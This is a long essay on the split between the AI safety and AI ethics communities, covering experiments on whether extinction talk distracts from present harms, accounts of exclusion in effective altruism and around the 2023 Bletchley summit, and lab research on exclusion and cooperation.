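In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) want people to stop sorting papers into safety and ethics, which anyone who compares the two fields has to do. They borrow the idea of "ideological sorting" from research on political conflict, where it means forcing many different opinions into a few mutually exclusive groups. As sorting increases, fewer people hold a mixture of views, so there are fewer people whom both sides trust to say when the other side has a point. Stereotypes then go uncorrected, and each group becomes more likely to treat a disagreement about evidence as a fight against an enemy.

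Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the camps differ. They think one of the main disagreements is about whether people will ever build AI agents that nobody can control. The ethics side considers this risk negligible for the foreseeable future. They also see a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But people also disagree about open models, corporate power and how quickly AI will improve, and these disagreements don't closely follow the division between the two camps.

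In a public debate in June 2023, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell joined Yann LeCun in arguing that AI poses no existential threat. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) counts Mitchell among the ethicists. Many ethicists want heavy regulation, which LeCun prominently opposes. Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, would rather see ethics and safety united against people like LeCun, who fear that caution will slow progress. That alliance makes sense for someone who wants stricter rules, but it would still leave two opposing camps.

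The research on political conflict makes it plausible that sorting has worsened the dispute in AI, but Bristow and colleagues don't test this. The dispute may also have come first and caused the sorting. Their advice would be useful in either case. They suggest that people say publicly when they agree with the other side and test disputed claims wherever they can. They acknowledge that some researchers reject the idea of bridging the divide.

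### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Researchers have tested the distraction argument, the disputed claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The journal *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes: "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The argument assumes that attention is limited, so that more for one subject means less for another. Häggström points out that alarm about extinction might instead make people take the dangers of AI more seriously in general, and that some of the extra attention and money would then go to bias and privacy. He describes an early study that tracked various signs of interest in AI ethics through 2023, when extinction was suddenly in the news. Interest in ethics seemed to rise substantially, but so much else happened in AI that year that nobody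 can say what caused it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) dealt with that problem in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* by running three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to see either five news headlines with opening paragraphs on one topic (existential risks, immediate harms or benefits) or no headlines at all. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

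Headlines about existential risk raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, whereas distraction would have lowered it. In the third, that rating rose by 0.12 points, but the increase was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Regardless of which headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

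One result does favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. If the headlines distract people, the effect is probably small or inconsistent.

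The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured what members of the public thought shortly after reading five headlines. Critics of extinction talk often worry more about its effect on regulators, journalists and funders. A legislative committee has limited time and must choose which dangers to discuss, whereas a survey participant can rate them all as serious. Critics also argue that extinction talk helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful and by steering regulators towards hypothetical systems. That could happen even if the public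 remained just as worried about bias.

The distraction argument also depends on how large the extinction risk is. Moving some attention to a substantial risk may be right, whereas any money spent on a negligible one is wasted. Evidence that the public can worry about both extinction and AI's present harms removes one reason for keeping the two subjects apart, but it doesn't settle the disagreement over the size of the risk.

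### What a wider field could lose

A field that drops its defining question may lose the people and money devoted to that question. Many people came to AI safety to prevent extinction, often through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. If "AI safety" came to mean any work that makes AI more reliable, a donor to the field might end up paying for image classifiers that cope with noisy data. Companies already have commercial reasons to fund that work, but far fewer to study how a superintelligence might deceive its owners. A student who wanted to study deception might leave after finding that supervisors and prize committees preferred other subjects.

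This is as much a conjecture as the claim that the narrow definition drives people away. One way to test it would be to compare grants and applications before and after a research programme widened its remit. Häggström's point about attention applies to money too, because a wider field might attract new donors without losing the old ones. In their 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging has drawbacks. Separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that a forced synthesis might weaken, and researchers who stay out of the dispute can get on with technical work and keep their funding out of politics.

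A field can be open without dropping the question, though, and none of these researchers proposes dropping it. Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions give different teams responsibility for different concerns. For example, a university could hire anyone who does good work on controlling AI systems, whatever their reasons, while a foundation earmarked a grant for preventing extinction. A computer scientist who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible could get a job at the university, publish at the main conferences and help decide what her department studies. She would not be eligible for the earmarked grant, and whether she felt included would probably depend on how much of the field's money came with that condition.

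## How people left out describe their exclusion

Perceived marginalisation is a person's belief that a group discounts their view or keeps them from influence, whether or not it does. People who have described it range from those who doubt that superintelligence is near to those who want governments to ban it. Most of the personal accounts come from effective altruists and LessWrong users, who write a lot publicly about their own communities. The best-documented dispute outside those circles began with an open letter to a British prime minister.

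### Twenty-eight drafts

At the end of 2021, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They were early-career researchers in the field and took existential risk seriously. In a post about the paper, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written.

More than 20 people reviewed Cremer and Kemp's paper before it was published, about half of them chosen because they would probably be sceptical, and the published text was version 28. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in quarrels over whether to publish it, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the writers they criticised would be upset.

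Cremer wrote that some reviewers assured her and her co-author that the community welcomed criticism, then tried to stop the paper's publication. These reviewers, often senior scholars, feared that anyone who criticised the central figures of effective altruism would be unable to get money from its funders, such as Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. Cremer said she didn't know whether the fear was justified. Other effective altruists thanked the pair privately but asked not to be named.

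Some responses were friendlier. Cremer said that many reviewers argued with the paper on its merits and improved it. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied that he was pained to hear what had happened and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. Cremer thought the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, but this is only an impression from about 20 reviewers, half of them picked for their likely scepticism.

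### Pressure to think the risk is high

In 2023 a former student organiser complained that university groups were steering students towards AI safety instead of teaching them to choose between causes. MacAskill replied that he too had experienced what felt like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of existential risk from AI. He worried that he might have had very different views if he had been around different people.

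He suggested two explanations. Someone who thinks the world is about to end will see a person who disagrees as useless at best and a source of misinformation at worst. And a student group can count the AI safety researchers it has produced more easily than the members who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He added that leading researchers were often less certain than the general mood suggested, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford were pretty sceptical of existential risk from AI. So a sceptical student could feel alone even though professional philosophers and economists employed by the movement agreed with her.

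MacAskill's best guess at a remedy was to give AI safety its own movement, separate from effective altruism. One commenter worried that this would further reduce the variety of opinion, because people with different priorities would stop meeting.

Accounts from 2025 and 2026 come mostly from people who doubt that AGI is near. Such people may still want to prepare for a later danger, so their view differs from thinking the risk is negligible. In 2025 a commenter in the discussion thread *Neel Nanda's quick takes* wrote that near-term AGI had "sucked most of the oxygen out of the room" in effective altruism, which had cared only about global poverty when the commenter joined. In a similar post that year, a long-standing member wrote that they felt disappointed and alienated because the subject had taken over the movement. The member also complained about sexual harassment, racism and jargon,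 so they might have become disillusioned even without the focus on AI. Readers replied that they hoped the member would stay.

A newcomer to the effective altruists' online forum described being penalized for a comment that pointed out the irony of debating rights for AI while people still contest basic human rights. Readers voted the comment down, which gave the newcomer a negative score, and the forum began requiring a wait of at least five days between posts. The newcomer then wrote a post arguing that unsafe AI already exists because it learns from unsafe humans. Readers voted that down within hours, and nobody replied.

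### People who want AI stopped

People who want to stop AI development also feel dismissed. In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote on X that effective altruists appealed to modesty when it suited them, to dismiss "unpalatable views and strategies". He said that they and Anthropic's leaders assume, until someone proves otherwise, that companies can solve alignment and that governments can't coordinate. In his view, anyone who wants to stop development therefore has to disprove both assumptions, and looks immodest for speaking loudly.

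Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. He pointed out that Dario Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, and that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of doom at 50%. Alexander also accused MIRI and a few people from PauseAI of trying to sabotage every strategy except their own, and said he increasingly felt like "a chump" for trying to cooperate.

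A third participant, who regularly talked to the people Bensinger was criticising, called his description a strawman and reported never feeling pressure from them to play down concerns. The participant said the main argument against giving MIRI more influence is that its beliefs are wrong and it argues for them badly. This objection is about the merits of MIRI's case, but MIRI would still lose influence because of it.

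Supporters of regulation had made a similar complaint a few years earlier, when many people in AI safety put their hopes in technical work. Around the end of 2022, in a discussion of an essay by Katja Grace, Andrew Critch wrote that it felt fraught even to suggest on LessWrong that outsiders might recognise existential risk and be worth working with. He said that one or two dozen people at the core of the community had called people in AI governance delusional or treated them as if they were.

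A user who worked at OpenAI called Critch's accusation hyperbolic and unfair, because the whole field of AI governance rests on the idea he said people dismissed. Critch replied that this user wasn't typical, and that dozens of people he had met would regard a job at OpenAI as a betrayal of the community. A safety researcher from Berkeley said he would be shocked to hear anyone say that. Another commenter then said something fairly close to it, that most people who had worked on alignment at OpenAI had probably caused great harm. They could all have been reporting honestly, because they knew different people.

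### A summit for about 100 people

On 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members, coordinated the letter with two digital rights campaigns, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed.

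In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories wrote that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". They called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", and objected to a closed-door event about the remote risks of systems built by companies that now wanted to shape the rules. They wanted the event to discuss people who lose their jobs or are refused fair loans because of an algorithm, and people living under biometric surveillance. Their central request, quoted in Cantwell-Corn's (2023) announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, was for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

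Baroness O'Grady, a former leader of the TUC, had asked whether the government would invite the federation to the summit. Viscount Camrose said in a written reply on 26 October (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023) that the summit would deal with risks from the most advanced systems and was not about the labour market. He thanked the unions for their analysis and said he looked forward to hearing from them afterwards, but he didn't say whether the TUC would be invited. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, had blamed the venue, which he said had room for only 100 guests.

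Sunak also defended the choice of subject. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports his view that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk at that point, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised. The article also reports the signatories as claiming that workers and communities had no representation at all. Their own words about civil society were milder, and complaints about exclusion can easily become stronger in this way as people repeat them.

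The day after the letter appeared, the UK government updated its account of whom it had consulted. *AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that hundreds of people and organisations took part in 24 preparatory events and raised concerns about bias, deepfakes and lost jobs. It names six partners for this work: two national academies, a technology trade body, an AI research institute, a network of company founders and the national standards body. None was a union or a human rights group, though ministers also met community groups.

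Voice is the chance to state one's view before a decision is made, whether or not one has power over the result. The government could fairly say that it had offered many people a voice, but the signatories wanted power over the agenda, which they couldn't get from roundtables held in other buildings.

Members of Parliament raised further exclusions in a debate on 9 November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Kevin Brennan asked why the government had left out the creative industries. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied that the summit had lasted only two days and that "not everybody could be engaged". Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party complained that the government had kept out the devolved administrations. Donelan said that AI was not a devolved matter and that her government had represented the people of Scotland.

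She defended inviting China by saying that a serious conversation about AI needs the leading AI nations. The government therefore seems to have chosen many of its guests for their power over advanced AI, whether or not they shared its views. That rule makes sense if advanced AI is the right subject, but the signatories had disputed that it was.

Some of the people invited to the summit were also dissatisfied. About one in ten participants, many of them from civil society, found the discussion inadequate, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. Eleven of the organisations that attended published their own letter criticising the summit's priorities.

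The outsiders did get some attention. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), the Financial Times covered the letter first, and much of the reporting on the summit then mentioned it. Connected by Data also brought together 11 members of the public to follow the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit, and they produced seven recommendations. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley mentions fairness, bias and privacy, but its drafters had probably settled most of the wording before the letter appeared.

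### Insiders on insularity, and the suspicion of motives

In 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about their own community. Transformer reports that their main complaints were that it was too insular and that its arguments were overly theoretical. The experts were prominent members of the field, so resentment at being shut out doesn't easily explain their answers.

Part of the community has changed in the two years since the interviews. MIRI, which had long regarded persuading the general public as a distraction, has turned to public campaigning, and Soares spoke at the march in San Francisco in March 2026. But the complaint persists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

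One of the 17, Richard Ngo, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. He thought the community relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals and neglected its public image. He said an outsider finds it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations", especially when they lead people to do the same things as deliberate power-seeking. Someone who sincerely wants to prevent extinction and someone who just wants power may both raise a lot of money, place allies in government and join a leading company, in which case these actions don't help the outsider tell which one she is dealing with.

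Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said of the AI companies that if people extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong. The signatories of the summit letter were similarly suspicious of companies that build advanced systems and then offer to help write the rules.

Ngo's reasoning also applies to the people asking to join. A union that demands to be included may want to protect its members, or it may want influence for its own sake. Outsiders can learn more about a group's motives from conduct that a power-seeker would avoid, such as paying for independent criticism or letting other people set the agenda. MacAskill's offer to fund critics would help with this if the critics could publish what they liked.

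Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, describes a lack of representation rather than being rejected. He co-founded The Frame, which trains people to make videos and other content about AI safety. If people like him have no voice, he told Transformer, "there is no way in hell that you're making a solution that benefits me". He complains that a field with hardly anyone like him can't know what he needs. A coalition might have this problem without turning anyone away, and organisers who count only the people they refused won't notice it. Singh also thinks the field rarely tries anything without concrete proof that it will work, which makes it hard to start recruiting more widely before anyone has shown the benefits.

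### Ignored, contradicted, unfunded or punished

These people describe at least four kinds of treatment, and the evidence for each is different.

The clearest case of being ignored is the newcomer's post about unsafe humans, which got votes but no replies. The lack of replies is hard to interpret, since readers may have found the argument dangerous, dull or too familiar. Not every sceptic on that forum is ignored. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) hoped that a financial crash in AI would lead effective altruists to do some soul-searching, and readers gave the post a score of 39. Two later posts by Bouchard scored lower, but readers still responded to them. One from June 2026 had a score of −7 and 20 comments, and an October post about "sloppy research" behind fears of superhuman AI had a score of 14 and 8 comments.

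Bensinger and Alexander mostly contradict each other in their dispute. Critch's case is mixed, because "delusional" is an insult, and people who hear it may stop making their argument even if nobody stops them. Ordinary disagreement can also become exhausting when almost everyone in a group disagrees with you. A sceptic who gets ten polite objections to every post has to answer all of them, while each critic writes only one.

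The evidence about money is weaker than the complaints suggest. Cremer and Kemp reported a fear of losing funds but said they didn't know whether it was justified. In a long joint critique of the movement, a group of effective altruists claimed that its institutions often hire and fund inexperienced people with the right values ahead of outside experts. They added that a couple of them had left in disappointment or been pushed out over their views, but didn't give enough detail for anyone to check. Beliefs about funding can also be wrong. In the discussion of MacAskill's comment, one person recalled hearing that only about 10% of Open Philanthropy's money went to causes other than the long-term future, then noted that this seemed to be mistaken.

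None of these people describes a particular grant that a funder refused because of their opinions. Such cases may well exist unreported, since funders rarely give that as a reason and rejected applicants have little to gain by going public. Fear of losing money can also keep people quiet whether or not it is justified.

Punishment means making someone worse off because of what they said. Cremer and Kemp's loss of friends and mentors comes closest, although we have only one side of those quarrels, and a mentor might have left over the paper's quality. The newcomer's five-day wait is a small but well-defined penalty. A low score triggered it, rather than an organiser's decision, so a rule meant to discourage spam or rudeness can also slow down someone who only expressed an unpopular opinion.

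### Claims that a community may reasonably ignore

One reader answered the newcomer's complaint about the forum by arguing that any intellectual community sorts claims into three groups: those it takes as a starting point, those it thinks are probably wrong but worth discussing, and those it considers too misguided to engage with. Biologists don't debate theistic alternatives to evolution, and historians don't answer every conspiracy theory. Ignoring some claims therefore proves little about a community's health, though a very small middle group would be a bad sign.

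People whose claims are dismissed because their arguments are bad will usually think they were dismissed out of dogmatism. Their experience will be much the same as that of people who really did face dogmatism, and both will feel that the community dismissed them unfairly. The reader accepted that people who feel this way are sometimes right, and thought it quite tricky to say what evidence would settle a particular case.

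This is a good answer to anyone who treats a single ignored post as proof of intolerance, but a much weaker defence of ignoring the negligible-risk view in general. Biologists agree almost unanimously about evolution, whereas AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk range from almost nothing to near certainty, with well-known scientists at both ends. If a community refuses to discuss a position with that much expert support, it needs a better reason than the fact that every community ignores something. It can still skip a poor argument for the position or decline to repeat the same debate every week.

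A working group has another reason to limit debate, because people planning a campaign for an AI treaty can't reargue at every meeting whether AI is dangerous. The joint critique of effective altruism conceded that people need to share some beliefs to work together, but said the movement was in no danger of becoming too diverse.

### What a proper survey would ask

All these accounts come from people who chose to speak, so they aren't a representative sample and can't be used to estimate how often exclusion happens. People who left quietly are missing, and a few very active writers can account for many of the posts. The sample also favours people who write well in English and still care enough to complain.

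These accounts also lack a comparison group. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that sceptics send a funder 50 applications and win 5 grants, while everyone else sends 1,000 and wins 100. Both groups succeed 10% of the time, but 45 sceptics might blame their refusal on their views. If five of them write about it, readers will see five stories of exclusion but won't read about the 900 other applicants the funder turned down.

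A proper survey would start from lists of people who applied for grants, submitted papers, attended events or joined groups over several years, including those who have since left. It would need a separate sample of people whom nobody had approached, such as union officials and researchers in India, because they won't be on those lists. It would also ask respondents to estimate extinction risk, so that researchers could compare sceptics with the majority and with people who expect catastrophe.

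Researchers should ask people about events before asking about feelings. They could ask whether someone applied for money in the past year, what happened, and what reason the funder gave. They could also ask whether anyone had asked the person not to publish something, and whether the person had kept back an opinion about AI risk and what they expected to happen if they voiced it. People with conventional views should answer the same questions, because many of them also feel ignored. Researchers could also ask reviewers to score proposals that differ only in the applicant's stated estimate of extinction risk, which would test for bias without relying on anyone's memory.

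These accounts differ on what people did after being excluded, which would matter most to someone building a coalition. The unions and campaigners asked for more involvement after the government left them out. Some effective altruists drifted away. Alexander said he supported MIRI's fight for a pause in theory and would have liked to help in practice, but worried that MIRI would use any support to attack other safety advocates.

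## What experiments show about exclusion and cooperation

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when they think a firm, a party or a state is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and try to change it by complaining or proposing something better, which he called voice.

People whom a coalition never admits can ask again to join, go elsewhere, or work against it. Psychologists have tested how people respond to being excluded. Economists have mostly studied the groups that exclude others, and their results are much more favourable to exclusion.

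### Being ignored in a ball game

Much of the evidence on how exclusion feels comes from Cyberball, a computer game in which participants think they are tossing a ball to two or three other people online, but a program controls the other players. In one version, everyone gets the ball equally often. In the other, participants receive it twice at the start and then, with no explanation, the other players throw it only to each other.

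*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball experiments with 11,869 participants. On the first measure in each experiment, often of participants' sense of belonging or control, ignored players scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average ignored player felt worse than about 91% of included players. On the last measure, taken about five minutes after the game on average, the gap was 0.76 standard deviations. The gap didn't depend noticeably on participants' sex, age or country, but their average age was about 20 and hardly any samples came from outside the West.

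The effects varied so widely between experiments that in some settings the true difference is probably close to zero. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Hartgerink and colleagues don't suspect this, because even a small experiment will usually detect an effect of this size. Their argument is good evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence for its exact size.

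The figure also provides little evidence about cooperation, because only 14 of the 120 first measures concerned how participants treated other people or felt towards them. On those measures the effect was weaker and depended more on the circumstances. Cyberball mainly shows that even a trivial exclusion hurts, and according to a review by Kawamoto, Ura and Nittono (2015), *Intrapersonal and interpersonal processes of social exclusion*, it does so even when participants dislike the people ignoring them. A sceptic might therefore mind being ignored by a campaign she doesn't respect.

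Researchers disagree somewhat about how long the hurt lasts. Kawamoto and colleagues describe an experiment in which ignored players had recovered their sense of belonging and self-esteem after 45 minutes. But in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, ignored participants still reported a more negative impact several hours after leaving the laboratory, even though the researchers had already explained the game to them. Both results may be right, because people can feel fine again and still think badly of the experience. Someone excluded from a coalition may likewise recover the same day but still remember who excluded them.

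### Less help, or new friends

In seven experiments, Twenge, Ciarocco and colleagues told some participants that they would end up alone later in life, or that the other participants had rejected them (*Social exclusion decreases prosocial behavior*, 2007). These people then donated less money to a student fund, wouldn't volunteer for further experiments and were less helpful after a mishap. They also cooperated less in a game in which the players' interests partly conflicted.

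The student fund hadn't rejected the participants, so they weren't just taking revenge. But being told to expect lifelong loneliness is much harsher than being told in a letter that a campaign has enough signatories.

Gerber and Wheeler (2009), in *On being rejected*, pooled 88 studies and found that rejection lowered people's mood by about half a standard deviation but did not dull their emotions. This counts against Twenge and colleagues' suggestion that rejection makes it harder to empathise by temporarily dulling people's emotions, although rejected people might be less helpful for some other reason.

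A 2007 study by Maner and colleagues had more hopeful results. According to Kawamoto and colleagues, the study found that excluded people were more willing to make new friends through a student service. Maner theorizes that excluded people become friendlier when they see a chance of being accepted. Other researchers found that excluded people copied a new partner's gestures more, which people tend to do when they want to be liked. But excluded people are usually friendlier towards people who took no part in the exclusion. They tend to be aggressive towards whoever excluded them, and sometimes towards bystanders too.

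Both sets of results would be bad for a coalition that later wanted help from a sceptic it had rejected. On Twenge's account she becomes less helpful in general, while on Maner's she becomes more helpful to somebody else, perhaps a rival campaign or an industry group that wants a well-known computer scientist on its side.

Gerber and Wheeler offer another way to reconcile the results. They think rejection threatens people's sense of belonging and control, and that people will try to regain control first, even if that means being unpleasant. In experiments where participants had to choose between belonging and control, rejected people behaved more antisocially (an effect of 1.17 standard deviations). In experiments where they had no way to regain control, they behaved more helpfully (1.21 standard deviations). If this carries over to politics, the sceptics most likely to retaliate are those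 with the means to do so, such as a scientist whom senators will invite to testify.

A later meta-analysis, *Testing effects of social rejection on aggressive and prosocial behavior* by Quarmley, Feldman and colleagues, is less favorable to Maner's theory. It combined experiments with a total of 3,864 participants.

| What participants could do | Number of studies | Effect of rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
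| Be aggressive | 19 | More aggression (0.41) |
| Be helpful | 7 | Less help (0.59) |
| Choose either | 15 | More aggression, less help (0.71) |

The figures are again in standard deviations. Quarmley and colleagues conclude that rejection reliably provokes aggression, and they doubt that it makes people more helpful. On average, the evidence supports Twenge's result more than Maner's. But Maner's theory predicts friendliness only towards people who might offer acceptance, so an average across all recipients can't refute it, and there were only seven studies of helpfulness.

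Laboratory aggression also differs greatly from political behaviour. Researchers typically measure it by how loud a blast of noise, or how much hot sauce, participants give someone. Surveys can cover behaviour in ordinary life, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in their results. Jin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between social exclusion and aggression*, found a moderate correlation of 0.38 between the two across 92 studies with 65,564 participants. Part of this correlation may arise because people avoid those who are already aggressive.

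People rejected by a coalition may be most likely to do nothing, but most of these experiments can't detect that because they give participants something to do. The multimotive model, a theory of how people respond to rejection, includes withdrawal as well as befriending or attacking others. In *When Does Rejection Trigger Aggression?*, Stubbs-Richardson, Sinclair and colleagues (2021) tested the model on two groups of high-school students. They also asked whether the students thought the rejection extended to their friends, because earlier research had linked that perception to aggression. Turning down one abrasive person might therefore cause less trouble than announcing that anyone who thinks extinction unlikely is unwelcome, because all the sceptics will know the announcement is about them.

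### How a group gains from the threat of expulsion

Economists study exclusion with public-goods games, in which each player decides how much money to pay into a shared pot. The pot grows and everyone gets an equal share, so the group does best if everyone pays in, but each player does better by keeping her money. A player who keeps her money and still takes a share of the pot is called a free rider.

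Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, put 16 students in each group and gave each of them 10 experimental dollars a round. (An experimental dollar was worth about 3.5 real cents.) A player who paid in *c* dollars earned 10 − *c* + 0.2 × the total in the pot. For every dollar she paid in, she got back only 20 cents, but the group as a whole got back $3.20. One round could go like this:

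| What the 16 players do | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pay in $10 | $32 | – |
| 15 pay in $10, one pays nothing | $30 | $40 |
| Nobody pays anything | – | $10 |

A player who expects the others to contribute can make an extra $8 by keeping her money. If everyone keeps their money, each player ends up with $10 instead of $32. In the ordinary version of the game, players contributed 67% of their money in the first round, 31% in the third, and 8% in the fifteenth and last.

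Cinyabuguma and colleagues then let players vote to expel one another after every round except the last. If at least half the group voted against someone, she had to spend the remaining rounds in a poorer group with the other outcasts, where she received only $5 a round. Everyone who had voted against her paid a small fee. Purely selfish players who knew the others were selfish too would never have voted to expel anyone, but the students did, probably because free riders annoyed them.

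The threat of expulsion was very effective at raising contributions. When players switched from the ordinary game to the version with voting, contributions in the main group started at 83% and reached nearly 98% by the twelfth round. When another set of students played the voting version twice, everyone left in the main group contributed everything they had from the tenth to the thirteenth round of the second game. Groups expelled fewer than three of their 16 members on average. Even counting the expelled players' low earnings, average earnings were higher in each of the 12 games with voting than in any of the four without it.

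Much of the benefit came from warnings. Players could see how many votes each person had received, and those who got some votes but too few to be expelled usually paid in more the next round. A coalition could copy this by telling a member what she is doing wrong before expelling her.

Most of the expelled players, however, had still been contributing something, just over $6 on average, so expelling them may have lost each remaining player about $1.20 a round. Players who contributed less also cast more votes against low contributors than generous players did. If campaigns work similarly, the members keenest to expel others may not be the ones who work hardest for the coalition.

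When voting stopped before the last round, contributions in the main group collapsed. Contributions fall less sharply in experiments where players can talk to each other or where generous players end up together. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that players who rely on the threat of exclusion never learn to trust one another. But students who played a second game with voting quickly went back to contributing nearly everything.

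Fear also makes it harder to tell who is committed. In another laboratory game, players gave less at first when their contributions were anonymous than when others could identify and punish them, but significantly more in a later stage. Contributions made under threat were a poorer guide to later behaviour. Similarly, a campaigner who fears losing her place may repeat the approved estimate of extinction risk, and the organisers won't learn of her doubts until she stops turning up.

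A group of 16 can spare a few members, but losing one matters more in a group of six. *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) reports an experiment with 96 students at the University of Bonn in groups of six. Each player had 10 tokens a round and earned 10 − *c* + 0.6 × the total in the pot, where *c* was the player's own contribution. If everyone contributed everything, six players earned 36 tokens each, but five earned only 30. Expelled players kept their 10 tokens a round but could no longer take part. Each group played ten rounds with votes on expulsion and ten without, and half the groups started with the voting rounds.

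The groups expelled 9 players in the first round alone and 33 in all, about a third of the students. The players who stayed contributed over 80% of their tokens after the first few rounds. If expelled players are counted as contributing nothing, the figure was around 70%, still well above the ordinary game, where contributions fell sharply. Expulsion also raised average earnings, but when expelled players were included, the increase was significant only at the 7% level.

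When a small group loses someone, those who remain must contribute much more to make up for the loss. If six players each pay in 5 tokens, each earns 23. If one leaves, the other five must each pay in 6.5 tokens, 30% more, to earn the same. The Bonn groups seem to have managed this, but a coalition of six organisations might not, especially if the organisation it expelled had most of the members.

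Economists have since tried other rules, such as excluding the lowest contributor automatically or varying how long people stay out, and the threat of exclusion seems to have raised cooperation each time. The option to leave can also discipline free riders, because generous players can threaten to walk out on them. *Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) found that letting people choose whether to take part in a single-round game increased cooperation. Exit, in Hirschman's sense, is therefore a way for insiders to apply pressure as well as a last resort for the disappointed. A campaign's most committed members could do this to a broad coalition by offering to write the letter only if it mentions extinction.

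### Being heard when the decision is already made

A coalition that won't give sceptics a say over its aims might still listen to them, which takes little effort. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested in 1990 whether being listened to helps. They had students work towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, and others only afterwards, when it was too late to change it. The rest had no chance to comment.

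Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when speaking could not change the outcome still rated it fairer than those who said nothing. A feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of being heard, so people seem to value a hearing partly for its own sake.

This result is encouraging for organisers who have already settled their text, but students have little at stake in a target set by an experimenter, so they may call the procedure fair and think no more about it. A union official whose members are losing their jobs will want to know what changed. The British government's preparatory events, for example, didn't satisfy the signatories of the summit letter.

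Consultation can also backfire when people think it is a sham. In 2012, de Vries, Jehn and Terwel surveyed 137 people in a healthcare organisation about "pseudo voice", in which managers ask for opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who thought their managers were doing this spoke up less, and there was more conflict among colleagues. The survey can't rule out that conflict made employees more cynical about their managers.

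Lind's students gained from speaking even though they knew it was too late to change anything, whereas the healthcare employees suspected their managers of only pretending to consult them. So it is probably better for organisers to say that the demand for a pause is fixed and ask for comments on how to enforce it than to invite open discussion of a text they have already finalised.

### From feeling ignored to leaving or fighting

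A dispute in the Church of England is closer to a divided coalition than any of these games. In the 1990s the Church began to ordain women as priests, and some members thought this betrayed the Church's identity. In 2002, Sani and Todman studied opponents of the change to find out why groups split. Those who thought the change had damaged the Church's identity felt less attached to the Church and were more inclined to leave with others who agreed, especially if they felt unable to voice their dissent.

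These people disagreed with their group over a belief, as sceptics in an AI coalition would, and the results fit Hirschman's idea that members who can voice their objections may do so instead of leaving. But Sani and Todman measured only what people intended to do. Someone who has already decided to leave may also be quicker to conclude that nobody listens. And the opponents had deep ties to the Church, whereas a computer scientist who has signed one letter can leave a coalition without causing a schism.

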